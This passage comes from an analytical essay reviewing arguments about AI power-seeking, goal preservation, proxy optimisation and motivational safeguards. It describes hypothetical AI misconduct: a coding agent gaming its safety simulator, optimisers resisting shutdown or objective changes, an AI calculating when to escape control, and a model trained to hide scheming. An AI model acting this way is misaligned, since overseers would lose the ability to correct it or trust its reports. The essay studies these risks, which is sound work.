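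To find out what rationality alone implies, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent with desires drawn at random from all possible desires. In a single choice between two acts, such an agent is exactly as likely to prefer one as the other, however someone describes them. He does find three biases in more complicated choices:

- The agent is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. In one case with three acts, the probabilities are about 38%, 33% and 29%.
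- It tends to keep its own desires. Suppose it can keep them and then choose freely between two prizes, or change them and end up with a prize that its new desires will pick. If it values all the results independently and in the same random way, it has two chances in three of preferring to keep its desires, since it can then take the better of two results.
- It favours choices that lead to more choices. If it can take the first of five prizes now or wait for the others, it takes the first only if it likes that one best, which happens one time in five.

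None of this amounts to a bias towards survival or resources. Gallow illustrates this with Russian roulette. The agent can stop playing and live, or pull a trigger that has a one-in-six chance of killing it. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. Playing leads to more choices than stopping does, so an agent with random desires will probably play.

The equal odds in a single choice are a weak objection to Bostrom, because power is useful for later choices and here there are none. Russian roulette is a better objection, but it depends on a strange set of desires. Drawing desires at random from all possible ones produces agents that want to have survived exactly seven rounds, much as a suitably chosen utility function rewards one exact series of twitches. An agent that wants paperclips doesn't care how many rounds it has survived. Each pull of the trigger reduces the number of paperclips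 it expects to make by a sixth and gains it nothing, so it stops playing.

This answer to Gallow also weakens the use of Turner's theorem as a forecast, because the theorem likewise counts every rearrangement of the rewards, however odd. A machine's behaviour will depend on which goals people are likely to give it, deliberately or by accident. Gallow reaches much the same conclusion and calls for less speculation and more study of the desires that AI systems actually have.

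He also warns against confusing "more likely than something else" with "likely". People asked for a number between one and a billion pick 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but they seldom pick either. The warning is fair, but even a low probability matters when the stakes are this high. His own mathematics implies that every option in a realistic choice has a minimum probability of being chosen. With three options, that minimum is one in four, even for a disastrous option. It falls quickly as the number of options grows, to about one in half a million with twenty.

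### Whether a rational agent must keep its goals

Bostrom expects a paperclip maximiser to resist any change to its goal. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that rationality requires this. They distinguish means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. The instrumental convergence thesis relies only on means-rationality. In their view, an agent that drops a goal does not violate means-rationality, because it never fails to take the required means to a goal it still has.

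One of their examples, in a critic's simplified version, concerns Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. She doesn't press it. She paints on the first day, as her goal requires, and stops on the second because she no longer wants a blue wall, so she doesn't seem to act irrationally at any moment.

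A critic in the LessWrong discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that Marian acts irrationally when she decides on the first day not to press the button, because she still wants the wall blue and knows it won't be blue unless she presses. The paper anticipates this objection and answers that an agent cannot have failed at a goal by abandoning it while it still has that goal, since the failure comes later, when the goal is gone. The critic responds that skipping a necessary means is irrational whether or not the failure has happened yet.

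The critic seems to be right about any agent that cares how the future turns out. Others in the discussion describe the disagreement using two ways of scoring the future. The agent can judge the whole future by its present goal, V₀, by adding up V₀(sₜ) over all future times, where sₜ is the state of the world at time t. Or it can judge each moment by the goal it will have then, Vₜ, by adding up Vₜ(sₜ).

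Suppose two actions each produce 10 paperclips today, but one also turns the agent into a cake maker. If only today counts, the agent has no reason to prefer either action. If 100 days count and it would otherwise make 10 paperclips on each, it protects its goal, because by that goal the choice is between 1,000 paperclips and 10. An agent that judged each future by the goal it would have then would lack this reason, and would swap its goal for one that is easier to satisfy, such as leaving things as they are.

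Southan concedes that preserving a goal is usually useful and does not claim to predict what machines will do, arguing only that instrumental rationality does not forbid an agent to drop its goals. Even if this is right, it offers little protection from a pure optimiser, because such an agent makes every choice to serve its objective, including the choice whether to keep that objective. A pure optimiser whose goal is to maximise paperclips next year will protect that goal today unless it expects that dropping it would lead to more paperclips.

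### How far an agent would go

Thorstad accepts that money would help with many of his goals. He still wouldn't rob a bank, even if he were sure to get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Most people want some money, few would steal a lot of it, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. He thinks this is partly because most people would fail and partly because they find the idea unappealing. Evidence that agents pursue power is therefore not evidence that they would pursue it until humanity had permanently lost control. He calls this stronger claim Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, and argues that nobody has established it.

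Many writers argue that AI systems will seek power catastrophically because they will have the wrong goals. Thorstad replies that some wrong goals are harmless, such as slightly overvaluing people drinking green tea. A catastrophe requires a machine that cares far too little about disempowering people, or one that values something else so much that an achievable amount of it outweighs the harm. He doubts that advanced systems would go so badly wrong, because language models already show a good grasp of morality. When he told GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to cure cancer as quickly as possible, it said that it would not give everyone tumours to speed up the research. But a model can know what people would object to without caring about it, as a con artist does.

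Thorstad also argues that Turner's theorem cannot support the stronger claim. The theorem concerns shutdown, and an agent can avoid shutdown without ruling anyone. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents would gather resources at the expense of others, and they say they do not yet understand when power-seeking disempowers other agents. Power in their sense also need not be sinister, since an agent might seek it to be in the best possible position to save the whales.

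Thorstad also objects to the counting of states. In place of its single shutdown state, the corridor example could have ten states in which the agent harmlessly counts sheep and can never leave. He calls such a place Dreamland. There would then be thirteen end states, and by the same reasoning one of the ten dreams would be best ten times in thirteen. If the theorem predicts behaviour, engineers could make most agents harmless by telling them about Dreamland. If a sensible agent would treat ten kinds of sheep-counting as roughly the same thing, we learn little from the number of states, including the original count of one shutdown state against three rooms.

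He also asks why it matters how an agent would behave if its values were rearranged. Someone who helps an old lady across the road might value helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two values would make this person a robber, but it doesn't follow that they came close to becoming one. Adding blackmail and murder to the options creates many more rearrangements that favour crime, but doesn't make the person any more likely to commit a crime.

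These objections seriously weaken the theorem as a forecast. How reassuring they are depends on whether training gives machines good values as reliably as a decent upbringing gives them to people, which nobody has shown. They also don't affect the argument about the coffee robot. Its goal is known, so there is no need to count possible goals, and a robot whose only goal is coffee gains nothing from Dreamland.

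Tarsney identifies when an agent with reason to seek some power would also have reason to seek nearly all of it. He defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position could be better for an agent that maximises expected utility, whatever its goals, so there is no need to compare different kinds of power. Nearly absolute power would be nearly as attractive. An agent with a good chance of getting it has a strong reason to try, unless failure would be very bad for its goals or it can already expect to achieve them very well without that power.

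To see how these conditions work, suppose an agent scores 1 if it takes over, 0 if it tries and fails, and 0.6 if it cooperates. It should try whenever its chance of success is above 60%. If cooperation were worth 0.99, that threshold would rise to 99%, so an agent that could get nearly everything it wanted peacefully would need to be almost sure of winning. Tarsney expects the argument to have much less predictive power in a world like today's, where even the most powerful people cannot hope for total control, and where seeking power is risky and rules out attractive alternatives such as a quiet private life.

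One agent can have power without reducing another's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that any one of them could have whatever toppings he or she suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza and nobody has lost any. But when two parties want different things and neither will give way, one can be sure of getting what it wants only if the other cannot stop it. A machine that wanted the Earth's metal for paperclips would be in this kind of conflict with people.

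### Agents with many motives

The four premises do not require the agent to have only one goal. Tarsney assumes that his agents maximise expected utility, but their utility functions can include any number of goals. The reward functions in Turner and colleagues' theorem can give every state a different value, so an agent with such a reward function may care to some extent about almost everything and will still usually avoid shutdown.

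Tarsney also considers agents that might dislike seeking power in itself. If such agents exist, we can't be certain that an agent will take power whenever it helps. But he suggests that an agent whose motives are unknown is as likely to be attracted to power as averse to it, so such agents might still lean towards power on balance.

People fit the first three premises well. Someone who wants children, a garden and a career as a violinist has good reason to stay alive, save money and learn new skills, and most people do these things. Other motives matter at the fourth premise. Thorstad's concern for other people doesn't make the bank's money less useful to him, but it gives him a reason not to take it. A large enough prize can outweigh such a reason, and some people with families, friends and religious scruples have seized power when they saw the chance. The argument is a reason to worry about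 any sufficiently capable agent, but it does not by itself show that a single-minded one is especially dangerous.

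## What happens to everything the objective leaves out

A machine that is skilled enough at pursuing its objective can destroy things people value if the objective omits them, even if the machine doesn't seek power over anyone. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) begins with the example of King Midas, whose wish covered only a small part of what he wanted. He asked that everything he touched turn to gold, got exactly that, and starved because his food turned to gold too.

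### Goodhart's law

Designers often can't measure what they want, so they give a machine a measurable proxy for it. A news site that wants well-informed readers, for example, might count clicks. Proxies are subject to Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who noticed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once officials used them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its familiar form, that a measure which becomes a target stops being a good measure. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) applies the law to the tests that developers use to compare AI systems. If the training data include the test questions, the score rises, but the ability it is supposed to measure may not improve.

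*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the effect of optimising a proxy depends on the measure, the available choices and the environment, so Goodhart's law doesn't imply that every proxy does harm. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) traces much of the difference to how often the proxy is wildly wrong. If each option's score is its true value plus an error, picking the highest scores favours large errors as well as high true value. If huge errors are common enough compared with huge true values, the very highest scores will come mostly from error. Pushing the score higher then becomes useless in milder cases and harmful in severe ones.

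Optimising a proxy can cause harm that falls far short of catastrophe. To establish a risk of catastrophe, one has to look at what happens to the things the proxy omits.

### One budget for everything

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell imagine a world with several attributes, and people always prefer more of each. The attributes draw on shared resources, so beyond some point raising one means lowering another. The machine's objective includes only some of the attributes, and the machine keeps improving its score for as long as it can.

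Their example is a site that recommends content. Its designers value the sum of four quantities: advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. Users' attention is finite, so the squares of the four quantities cannot add up to more than 100. Revenue and engagement are easier to measure, so the designers put only those two into the objective.

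For example, suppose no attribute can fall below zero. The site starts with 2 each for revenue and engagement and about 6.8 each for diversity and well-being, a total of 17.6. The machine raises revenue and engagement evenly. When all four attributes reach 5, the total is 20, the highest possible. But the machine's own score is then only 10 and can still reach 14.1, so it continues until revenue and engagement are about 7.1 each and diversity and well-being are zero. The total is then 14.1, lower than at the start.

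Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if this process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If any diversity remained, the machine could reduce it slightly and use the freed attention to raise revenue, so the process would not have converged. This happens even though the objective doesn't penalise diversity.

A drop from 17.6 to 14.1 is a bad result but hardly a catastrophe. For the loss to have no limit, two conditions must hold:

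- Changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Loosely, no amount of one good thing can make up for losing all of another.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough to be disastrous.

The earlier example of dividing 100 units between paperclips and everything else shows how both conditions work. Suppose p units go to paperclips and e units go to everything else. People value the result at ln p + 0.9 ln e, but the machine's objective is p alone.

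| Paperclips | Everything else | Value to people |
|---|---|---|
| 53 | 47 | 7.4 |
| 90 | 10 | 6.6 |
| 99 | 1 | 4.6 |
| 99.99 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| 99.999999 | 0.000001 | −7.8 |

The value has no lower limit, because people need at least a little of everything else. If some barrier reserved ten units for everything else, the machine would have to stop at 6.6 and the second condition would fail. If people valued p + 0.9e instead, they would put everything into paperclips themselves and the first condition would fail.

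The result holds for any objective that always rewards more of what it includes, however many things it includes. This supports Yudkowsky's remark about machines with a hundred goals. If a machine's objective covers ninety-nine of the hundred things that people value, the hundredth can still end up at its minimum. The theorem doesn't apply to objectives with a stopping point, such as the coffee robot's.

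### Objectives that mention everything

Neth (2026) objects that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider only objectives that leave something out, whereas a designer might instead include everything in simplified form. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) report this objection in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* and then show that including everything may not be enough.

One example is a machine that runs a restaurant and has an objective that includes both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. With a fixed budget, better ingredients mean fewer meals. If the objective gives too much weight to quantity, the highest score can come from serving as many meals as possible to customers who get no satisfaction. The machine will never waste money, since waste would lower both numbers. But it may choose any of the efficient compromises, including the one that people like least.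 Whether people are safe therefore depends on how bad the worst efficient compromise is, and in some settings it may be quite tolerable.

A machine can also have an objective that is right almost everywhere and still do the worst possible thing. Cross and colleagues describe a railway junction with two switches, which have four possible settings. People value three of them at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, which makes two trains collide, at 0. The machine's objective gives the first three the same values but gives the collision a value of 1, so the machine causes the collision. They prove that in a world with continuous variation, some objective like this one will pass any test that requires less than perfect agreement. They construct such an objective by adding a narrow spike to people's values at the worst possible point.

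This is weak evidence about real machines, because nobody would expect training to put a spike in exactly the worst place. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this, and that they have shown only that such objectives exist. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a more natural mistake, an objective that gives a little credit for holding the means to a goal. A machine with this objective may act like someone who saves for a house and never buys one. If it must wait a long time after reaching the goal before it can try again, it can score better on average by keeping the means for ever.

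### Harm through competence

One way to judge whether bad objectives are likely, and not just possible, is to ask how much a designer would have to tell a machine to make its objective safe. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) try to calculate this for consequentialist objectives, which score only outcomes. A designer who doesn't know how to cure cancer can still use one to reward a machine for curing it, whereas rewarding a machine for copying a doctor's actions requires a doctor who knows what to do. The drawback of scoring only outcomes is that the machine may find a method nobody would have allowed.

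Marklund and colleagues score outcomes from −1 to 1 by the designer's real values, and define catastrophe using two reference points. The first is the best result a machine could expect if it knew nothing about the world or what the designer wants. Their example is a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network, which falls over and lies on the floor, useless but leaving the world much as it was. The second is the result when a superintelligent machine maximises an objective unrelated to anybody's wishes, such as the output of a randomly wired network that turns camera images into scores. That machine would rearrange the world to produce whatever images scored well.

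Marklund and colleagues expect the superintelligent machine to do far more damage than the robot on the floor. They set a safety threshold somewhere between the two results and call anything below it catastrophic. That could mean the end of humanity or only the ruin of whatever the designer cared about.

In the main example, a utility company has a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software, maintain the programs that control an electricity grid. Its objective is to reduce power cuts and write code that passes simulated safety tests. Most power cuts happen because protective equipment shuts down when a sensor reading gets too high, so the agent raises the permitted readings and alters the simulator so that its code still passes. This reduces the number of power cuts but raises the risk of a catastrophic blackout. An agent taking random actions would be very unlikely to do this,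 because it would struggle to get even one code change accepted. The agent is dangerous because it is competent, whereas most machines become safer as they get better at their jobs.

This harm also differs from malicious harm. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) compares it to cutting down a rainforest, which is terrible for the animals but arguably much better for them than deliberate torture.

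In this later paper, published in November, they replace their definition of catastrophe. They call a definition from an early version of the March paper "problematic" because it relied on a guess about what a machine with an unrelated objective would achieve. The new definition starts from how things would go if nobody deployed the machine, and its lower reference point is a course of events unrelated to human preferences. In Minecraft, for example, that could be a random arrangement of blocks in place of a city that a player had spent years building. Catastrophe is then a matter of degree. In a worked example, the world without the machine is worth 7.8 and the unrelated course of events is worth 0, so a machine that reduced the value to 3.9 would have undone half of the benefit. This definition is better because it no longer assumes part of what the argument is supposed to show, but the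 theorem from March still uses the old reference points.

### How many bits a safe objective needs

Marklund and colleagues measure what the designer tells the machine in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Their first theorem sets a minimum for any objective that keeps a perfect maximiser at or above the safety threshold:

bits ≥ D × 1/a

D = t log₂(t/b) + (1 − t) log₂((1 − t)/(1 − b))

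Here t is the safety threshold. The baseline b is the average result of maximising an unrelated objective, plus half the standard deviation of that result. The attainability a is the highest chance, across all outcomes, that a capable machine could bring about a particular outcome if it tried.

D is roughly the cost of picking out one acceptable outcome. With a threshold of 0.5 and a baseline of 0.001,

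D = 0.5 × log₂ 500 + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.999) ≈ 4.48 − 0.50 ≈ 4 bits

The designer has to specify many acceptable outcomes, because he writes the objective before anybody knows which outcomes the machine will be able to reach. Similarly, someone writing a shopping list for a shop that stocks one product in a million must list about a million acceptable products to be reasonably sure of getting one. If the machine can reach a fraction a of all outcomes, the designer must list about 1/a acceptable ones.

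| Best attainability of any outcome | Minimum information | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 8 bits | 1 byte |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,000 bits | 500 bytes |
| 1 in a million | 4 million bits | half a megabyte |
| 1 in a billion | 4 billion bits | half a gigabyte |
| 1 in 10^15 | 4 × 10^15 bits | 500 terabytes |

Half a megabyte is about the text of a novel, and a company could easily collect that much information about people's preferences. Five hundred terabytes is about a billion novels. The conclusion that safe objectives are out of reach therefore depends heavily on attainability and far less on the baseline. A baseline a thousand times smaller would raise D only from 4 bits to about 9. These figures are minimums, so a designer who supplied half a megabyte would not necessarily get a safe machine.

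Marklund and colleagues have much larger numbers in mind. For the coding agent, an outcome is a complete record of everything it will observe, and they suggest that specifying one might take terabytes. A list of millions or billions of such outcomes would then take millions or billions of terabytes.

This estimate rests on the strong assumption that acceptable outcomes are extremely rare. D counts the bits needed to pick out an acceptable outcome, which can be far fewer than the bits needed to describe it in full. If one outcome in a thousand were acceptable, picking one out would take about ten bits, however long its description. For D to reach a terabyte at a threshold of 0.5, the baseline would need nearly five trillion zeros between the decimal point and the first nonzero digit. Extreme rarity is conceivable, since a random arrangement of a billion Minecraft blocks will practically never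 contain a city, but nobody has measured how rare acceptable outcomes are.

### Whether preferences generalise

The theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. If that were true, a designer who told the machine that a blackout on Monday is terrible would give it no information about how bad a blackout on Tuesday would be. Real preferences aren't like this, and any useful learning system generalises from one case to similar ones.

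Marklund and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, in which outcomes fall into known groups. All outcomes in a group have the same value, and the values of different groups are independent. The formula stays the same, except that a is now the chance that the machine can reach at least one outcome in a group, rather than one particular outcome. The minimum usually falls, because reaching any one of several outcomes is easier.

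How far the minimum falls depends on whether similar outcomes tend to be attainable together. Suppose a group contains 10^15 outcomes and each has one chance in 10^15 of being attainable. If either all of them are attainable or none are, the chance that the machine can reach any of them is also one in 10^15, and the minimum stays at 500 terabytes. If their chances are independent, the machine has about a 63% chance of being able to reach at least one, and the minimum falls to about 6 bits.

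Marklund and colleagues argue for the first possibility, reasoning that similar outcomes should be about equally attainable. That seems doubtful for a broad group such as "the grid runs all year without a blackout", because there are countless ways to achieve it and something that rules out one will usually leave others open. But some of those ways involve cutting off hospitals, so the designer would need narrower groups of outcomes, which are harder to reach. The true minimum could lie anywhere between the two figures, a range too wide to support the claim that safe objectives are practically impossible.

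Another assumption is that what people value has nothing to do with what is attainable. Marklund and colleagues themselves give a reason to doubt this in their November paper. People want oxygen, and the Earth has plenty of it, because people evolved here. Past generations have also changed the world to suit human tastes. This is somewhat reassuring while a machine can do only ordinary things, but less so if it can create conditions that no human ancestor encountered.

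### Whether designers can patch the objective

Anyone who caught the grid agent changing the sensor limits could add a penalty for it, which is the kind of repair LeCun had in mind in 2019. Marklund and colleagues accept that a designer can usually rule out a particular failure once somebody has identified it, but they argue that there are too many possible failures to list and exclude in advance.

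Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, compare this kind of patching to whack-a-mole, because each fix tends to be followed by a new trick in an area nobody was checking. They prove that if a task has more aspects than its evaluators check, an agent that responds to the evaluation will put too little effort into the unchecked ones. Their argument builds on 1991 work by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who found the same pattern among employees.

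Wang and Huang expect the problem to grow as AI systems gain more tools, because each pair of tools can interact. If every pair does, ten tools give 55 things to check, one for each tool and one for each pair, and a hundred tools give 5,050. Evaluators who can run five checks per tool would cover 50 of the 55 but only 500 of the 5,050. The loss Wang and Huang prove is relative to the best possible result, though, so an agent with that loss may still be much better than no agent.

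The theorems of Marklund and colleagues assume that the designer fixes the objective before the machine learns about its surroundings, so they do not cover correcting the objective afterwards. Marklund and colleagues recommend updating the objective continually, but leave open when this would prevent catastrophe.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give conditions under which updating the objective works. If the machine might waste resources, for example by destroying a great deal of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue, the only guaranteed way to avoid a loss is to switch it off at once. If it never wastes anything, the designers can do better by putting into the objective whichever attributes are currently worth most for the resources they use, letting the machine make a small improvement, and then choosing again. On the recommendation site, revenue and engagement are the right choice at the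 start. Once all four attributes reach 5, none is worth more than the others, and designers who are still monitoring the machine can switch it off with the total at 20.

Correcting an objective after problems appear works only if the machine changes the world slowly enough for people to react and does not stop them from changing its objective. A pure optimiser has an instrumental reason to prevent such changes, so the argument about omitted values and the argument about power support each other. Facebook could drop clicks as its measure because people noticed the problem, the damage was survivable and the ranking software did not resist. If a machine's first mistake caused a disaster, nobody would be able to correct its objective afterwards.

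Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a machine that must leave every omitted attribute unchanged. Any gain in its score would then be a real gain for people. But it is hard to tell a machine to leave alone many things that nobody has managed to write down.

### Why a little optimisation can beat a lot

All the figures for minimum information assume a perfect maximiser, which has an accurate model of its environment and always finds the best plan. Marklund and colleagues prove that a weaker machine can do good by pursuing an objective that would be disastrous if a perfect maximiser pursued it, a result they call Goldilocks' Law.

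In the model, the machine starts from a random choice among plans that look equally good to someone who knows nothing. The optimisation pressure, λ, then shifts that choice towards high-scoring plans by multiplying the probability of each plan with score r by e^(λr) and rescaling the probabilities so they sum to one. At zero pressure the score has no effect, and at very high pressure the machine almost always picks the highest-scoring plan.

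An invented example shows what happens in between. Out of 1,000 plans, 500 are useless, with a score and a real value of 0. Another 499 are useful, with a score and a real value of 1. The last plan tampers with the scoring, so it has a score of 2 but a real value of −1.

| Optimisation pressure λ | Average real value |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.54 |
| 10 | −0.96 |

Under moderate optimisation pressure, the machine picks useful plans instead of useless ones, and it rarely picks the harmful plan because that plan is only one in a thousand. Under high pressure, it finds the harmful plan nearly every time, even though its objective hasn't changed.

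The theorem is weaker than this example might suggest. It shows that, however little the designer can tell the machine, optimising some objective with some positive amount of pressure beats not optimising, provided some starting plans are better than others. The gain may be tiny, and the theorem doesn't specify where an engineer should stop. Limiting the pressure also means giving up some of what made a superintelligent machine attractive.

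Marklund and colleagues mention that developers already limit optimisation by penalising a language model for moving too far from its original version while they train it to score well, and by stopping this training early. Developers then usually freeze the model before people use it, so it is no longer adjusted to raise any score. A frozen model isn't explicitly maximising a consequentialist objective, but Marklund and colleagues leave open whether it might still behave as though it were.

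## Whether other motives or built-in limits would remove the danger

A pure optimiser weighs nothing against its objective. If that is what makes it dangerous, designers could give it a second motive, or a built-in limit that stops it short of extremes. The coffee robot is an easy test case because it gains so little by disabling its off switch, which raises its expected score only from 0.99 to 1.00.

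### A second motive for the coffee robot

Suppose the robot can disable the switch only by injuring the person who guards it, and its designers subtract w from its score if it injures anyone. Its expected score is 0.99 if it leaves the person alone and 1 − w if it injures them, so it leaves the person alone whenever w is above 0.01. In this case, a penalty one-fiftieth as large as the loss from failing to get the coffee would be enough to prevent the injury.

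Suppose a second robot has a bigger job. Its score rises with every unit it produces, without limit, and it will produce a million units unless somebody switches it off first, which again has a 1% chance. If it leaves the switch alone, it loses 10,000 units on average, so w must exceed 10,000. A weight of 100 is therefore too small, even though it is 10,000 times what was needed to protect the person from the first robot.

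If V is what a shutdown would cost the robot and p is the chance of a shutdown, the robot holds back when

w > pV

This condition does not depend on the number of motives. Both robots have two, and the ratio of stakes to restraint determines their behaviour. Yudkowsky is right that a machine with a hundred goals can be as bad as a machine with one, but a second goal can make a machine harmless if it is strong enough for the stakes of the machine's task.

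Making w enormous does not solve the problem, because the same weight has to work for jobs of every size. Suppose fetching a cup of hot coffee is worth 1 unit and has a 1 in 100,000 chance of scalding somebody. A robot with w above 100,000 will refuse to fetch it. But if the robot also runs a project worth 100 million units, with the same 1% chance of a shutdown, w has to be above a million to protect people from it. So no single weight makes this robot both safe on the project and willing to fetch coffee.

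The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses this difficulty in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* under the name "appropriate weight". An absolute ban gives a rule infinite weight, which he expects would make a machine obsess over tiny chances of breaking it. He prefers finite weights, though he allows that people might accept the drawbacks of an absolute ban on something as extreme as killing everyone.

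A weight also applies only to the acts the designers attach it to. A robot with a weight against injuring people could still lock the guard out of the kitchen or talk him into going home. Carlsmith calls this the problem of the "nearest unblocked neighbor" and thinks it is worst for a machine with very many routes to power. For example, blocking every route that involves lying may leave many others open.

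Carlsmith describes an AI's choice whether to escape human control in terms of four quantities. Ambition is how much it wants the power it would gain, and failure aversion is how much it wants to avoid a failed attempt. Inhibition is how strongly it objects to the methods, and satisfaction is how content it would be to go on obeying. Suppose that success is worth 100 to an AI, that failure costs it 20, that the methods cost it 30 either way, and that obeying is worth 15. With an even chance of success, an attempt is worth

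0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 20 − 30 = 10

and the AI obeys. With a 90% chance, the attempt is worth 58, and the AI rebels. Its motives are the same in both cases, so a test of its motives on a day when it was weak would not reveal what it would do once it was strong.

### Motives that restrain and motives that add danger

Pity and shame would raise w, and fatigue would at least slow the robot down, but other common human motives would make it more dangerous. If the robot feared being off as much as it would regret losing a hundred cups of coffee, it would lose the equivalent of 101 cups in a shutdown instead of 1. To protect the guard, w would then have to exceed 1.01, about a hundred times as much as before. A vengeful robot would count injuring someone who had switched it off as a gain. A robot that wanted the highest status in the building would have a reason to undermine everyone else in it, however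 much coffee it delivered.

A pure optimiser has neither the motives that provoke violence nor those that restrain it. It would not start a war over an insult, but it would also feel nothing about the casualties of a war that served its purpose. LeCun and Zador's reassurance about machines that lack the urge to dominate addresses only the motives that provoke violence. A machine without fear and rivalry is safer than one with them, but it still has no concern for the people it might harm (w is still zero).

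Nation states are powerful agents with mixed motives. Rory Svarc observes that they often have conflicting goals without destroying one another, and that a state can want power while caring at least modestly about people abroad. In a reply to critics of their work on how humanity might survive AI, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne sympathise with this objection, but answer that peace between states depends on deterrence. States can do each other serious damage, whereas people might be unable to deter a vastly more powerful machine. They also think that over thousands of years, the period they have in mind, states might well cause a catastrophe on the scale of extinction.

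If deterrence is a large part of why states survive, their survival is little evidence of how far a modest concern for others would restrain a machine that nobody could deter. A strong state facing a weak people is a closer comparison. A commenter on Byrnes's *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* cites Caesar's conquest of Gaul and the Belgian Congo as evidence of how little people's concern for others can restrain them.

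Cappelen and colleagues add that people might treat AI systems very badly, constantly destroying and replacing them and frustrating most of their goals. Machines with an interest in survival would then be more likely to do something catastrophic. In the condition above, this would raise p, the chance of a shutdown. If p were 50% instead of 1%, w would have to exceed 500,000 for the robot with a million units at stake.

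### What keeps people from being ruthless

Byrnes expects superintelligence to be ruthless unless somebody finds a way to prevent it. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), he attributes most people's lack of ruthlessness largely to an inborn drive for other people's approval. He treats the brain as a reinforcement learning system, which comes to favour whatever has brought reward. Food brings reward when a person is hungry, and so does seeing that a friend is pleased with them. The second reward, which he calls Approval Reward, comes to occur even when the friend is absent and the person only imagines what the friend would think. People therefore take pride in following rules even when nobody is watching.

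Byrnes uses this drive to explain behaviour that looks like cold calculation. He thinks that somebody who saves for three months to buy a car, apparently accepting discomfort now for a reward later, is usually proud of the plan already and may be telling friends about it. It would also explain why people don't guard their goals against change as Bostrom's paperclip machine does. People mostly want to have whatever desires their friends and heroes would admire, and those desires can change.

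Byrnes thinks that if somebody secretly pressed a reward button whenever a robot followed a rule, the robot would learn to want people to notice it following rules, rather than to value the rules themselves. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, he argues that learning systems of this kind turn "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying", and a wish for people to be happy into a plan that might include drugging them by force.

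*Foom & Doom 2*, another 2025 essay by Byrnes, describes how the world would look to someone without social drives. If such a person sees Ahmed queue for ice cream, they learn that queueing is a way to get ice cream. They may join the queue if they already want some, but seeing Ahmed there doesn't make them want to, just as seeing water go over a cliff doesn't make anyone want to jump. Most people do feel some urge to copy others and fit in, and Byrnes thinks they find it hard to imagine a capable mind that doesn't.

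Byrnes's forecast depends on the kind of AI. Language models learn from text written by people who have the drive, so they behave to some extent as if they had it too. Optimists and pessimists disagree about whether this will last as the models grow stronger, and he does not take a side. An agent that gets its abilities from reinforcement learning would lack the drive unless programmers wrote it into the reward, which nobody yet knows how to do. As far as he can tell, a theoretical agent that only maximises expected utility could not have it at all.

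The biology behind this is a hypothesis. Byrnes attributes the drive to a circuit in the hypothalamus, a small region deep in the brain, and describes his account as a sketch. A rival explanation for why people so seldom try to take over the world is that most would rather keep a decent life than gamble it for power. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by the philosophers William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley, suggests that this kind of caution is plausibly a large part of the reason. Both explanations may be right, but they support building different traits into a machine.

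Some readers of Byrnes's 2026 essay doubted that restraint needs a special drive. One argued that a person who only pretended to care about friends would soon lose them, because people are good at reading each other, and that this pressure was enough to make most people trustworthy. On this view, developers could put even more pressure on an AI, since they can watch everything it does, examine its internal workings and test it in invented situations. Byrnes replied that evolution shaped the human reward system over many generations, whereas programmers write an AI's rewards. A clever AI could also work out what its overseers wanted to see. If they trained it whenever they found signs of scheming inside it, they would be training it to hide those signs.

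The objection is persuasive as long as the overseers understand the AI better than it understands them. The reader who raised the objection expected the checks to improve along with the AI, and agreed that there would be trouble if they did not.

Another reader thought that developers could keep training an AI's good character while it learned, and put the chance of this working at over 50%. Byrnes answered that an AI inventing new fields of knowledge without human input would need some measure of success to learn from, and that enough of this learning would dilute its original character. His concern is fair for an AI left to itself for the equivalent of centuries, but it applies less to one whose developers keep supplying examples of good behaviour.

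### Copying the useful motives

If human restraint comes from particular drives, designers could try to copy those and leave out the rest. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes tries to choose which to copy. He would keep sympathy, which makes people want their friends to be happy, and the drive for approval. He would leave out the pleasure people take in an enemy's suffering and the urge to pick fights. He argues that a machine without spite could still oppose a bully out of sympathy for the victim.

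Sympathy can restrain the coffee robot when it is a minor consideration in a task set by someone else, but it would be less safe as the main objective of a superintelligence. A powerful machine with no other motive would try to maximise pleasure and minimise suffering, and Byrnes imagines it strapping everyone to tables with heroin drips.

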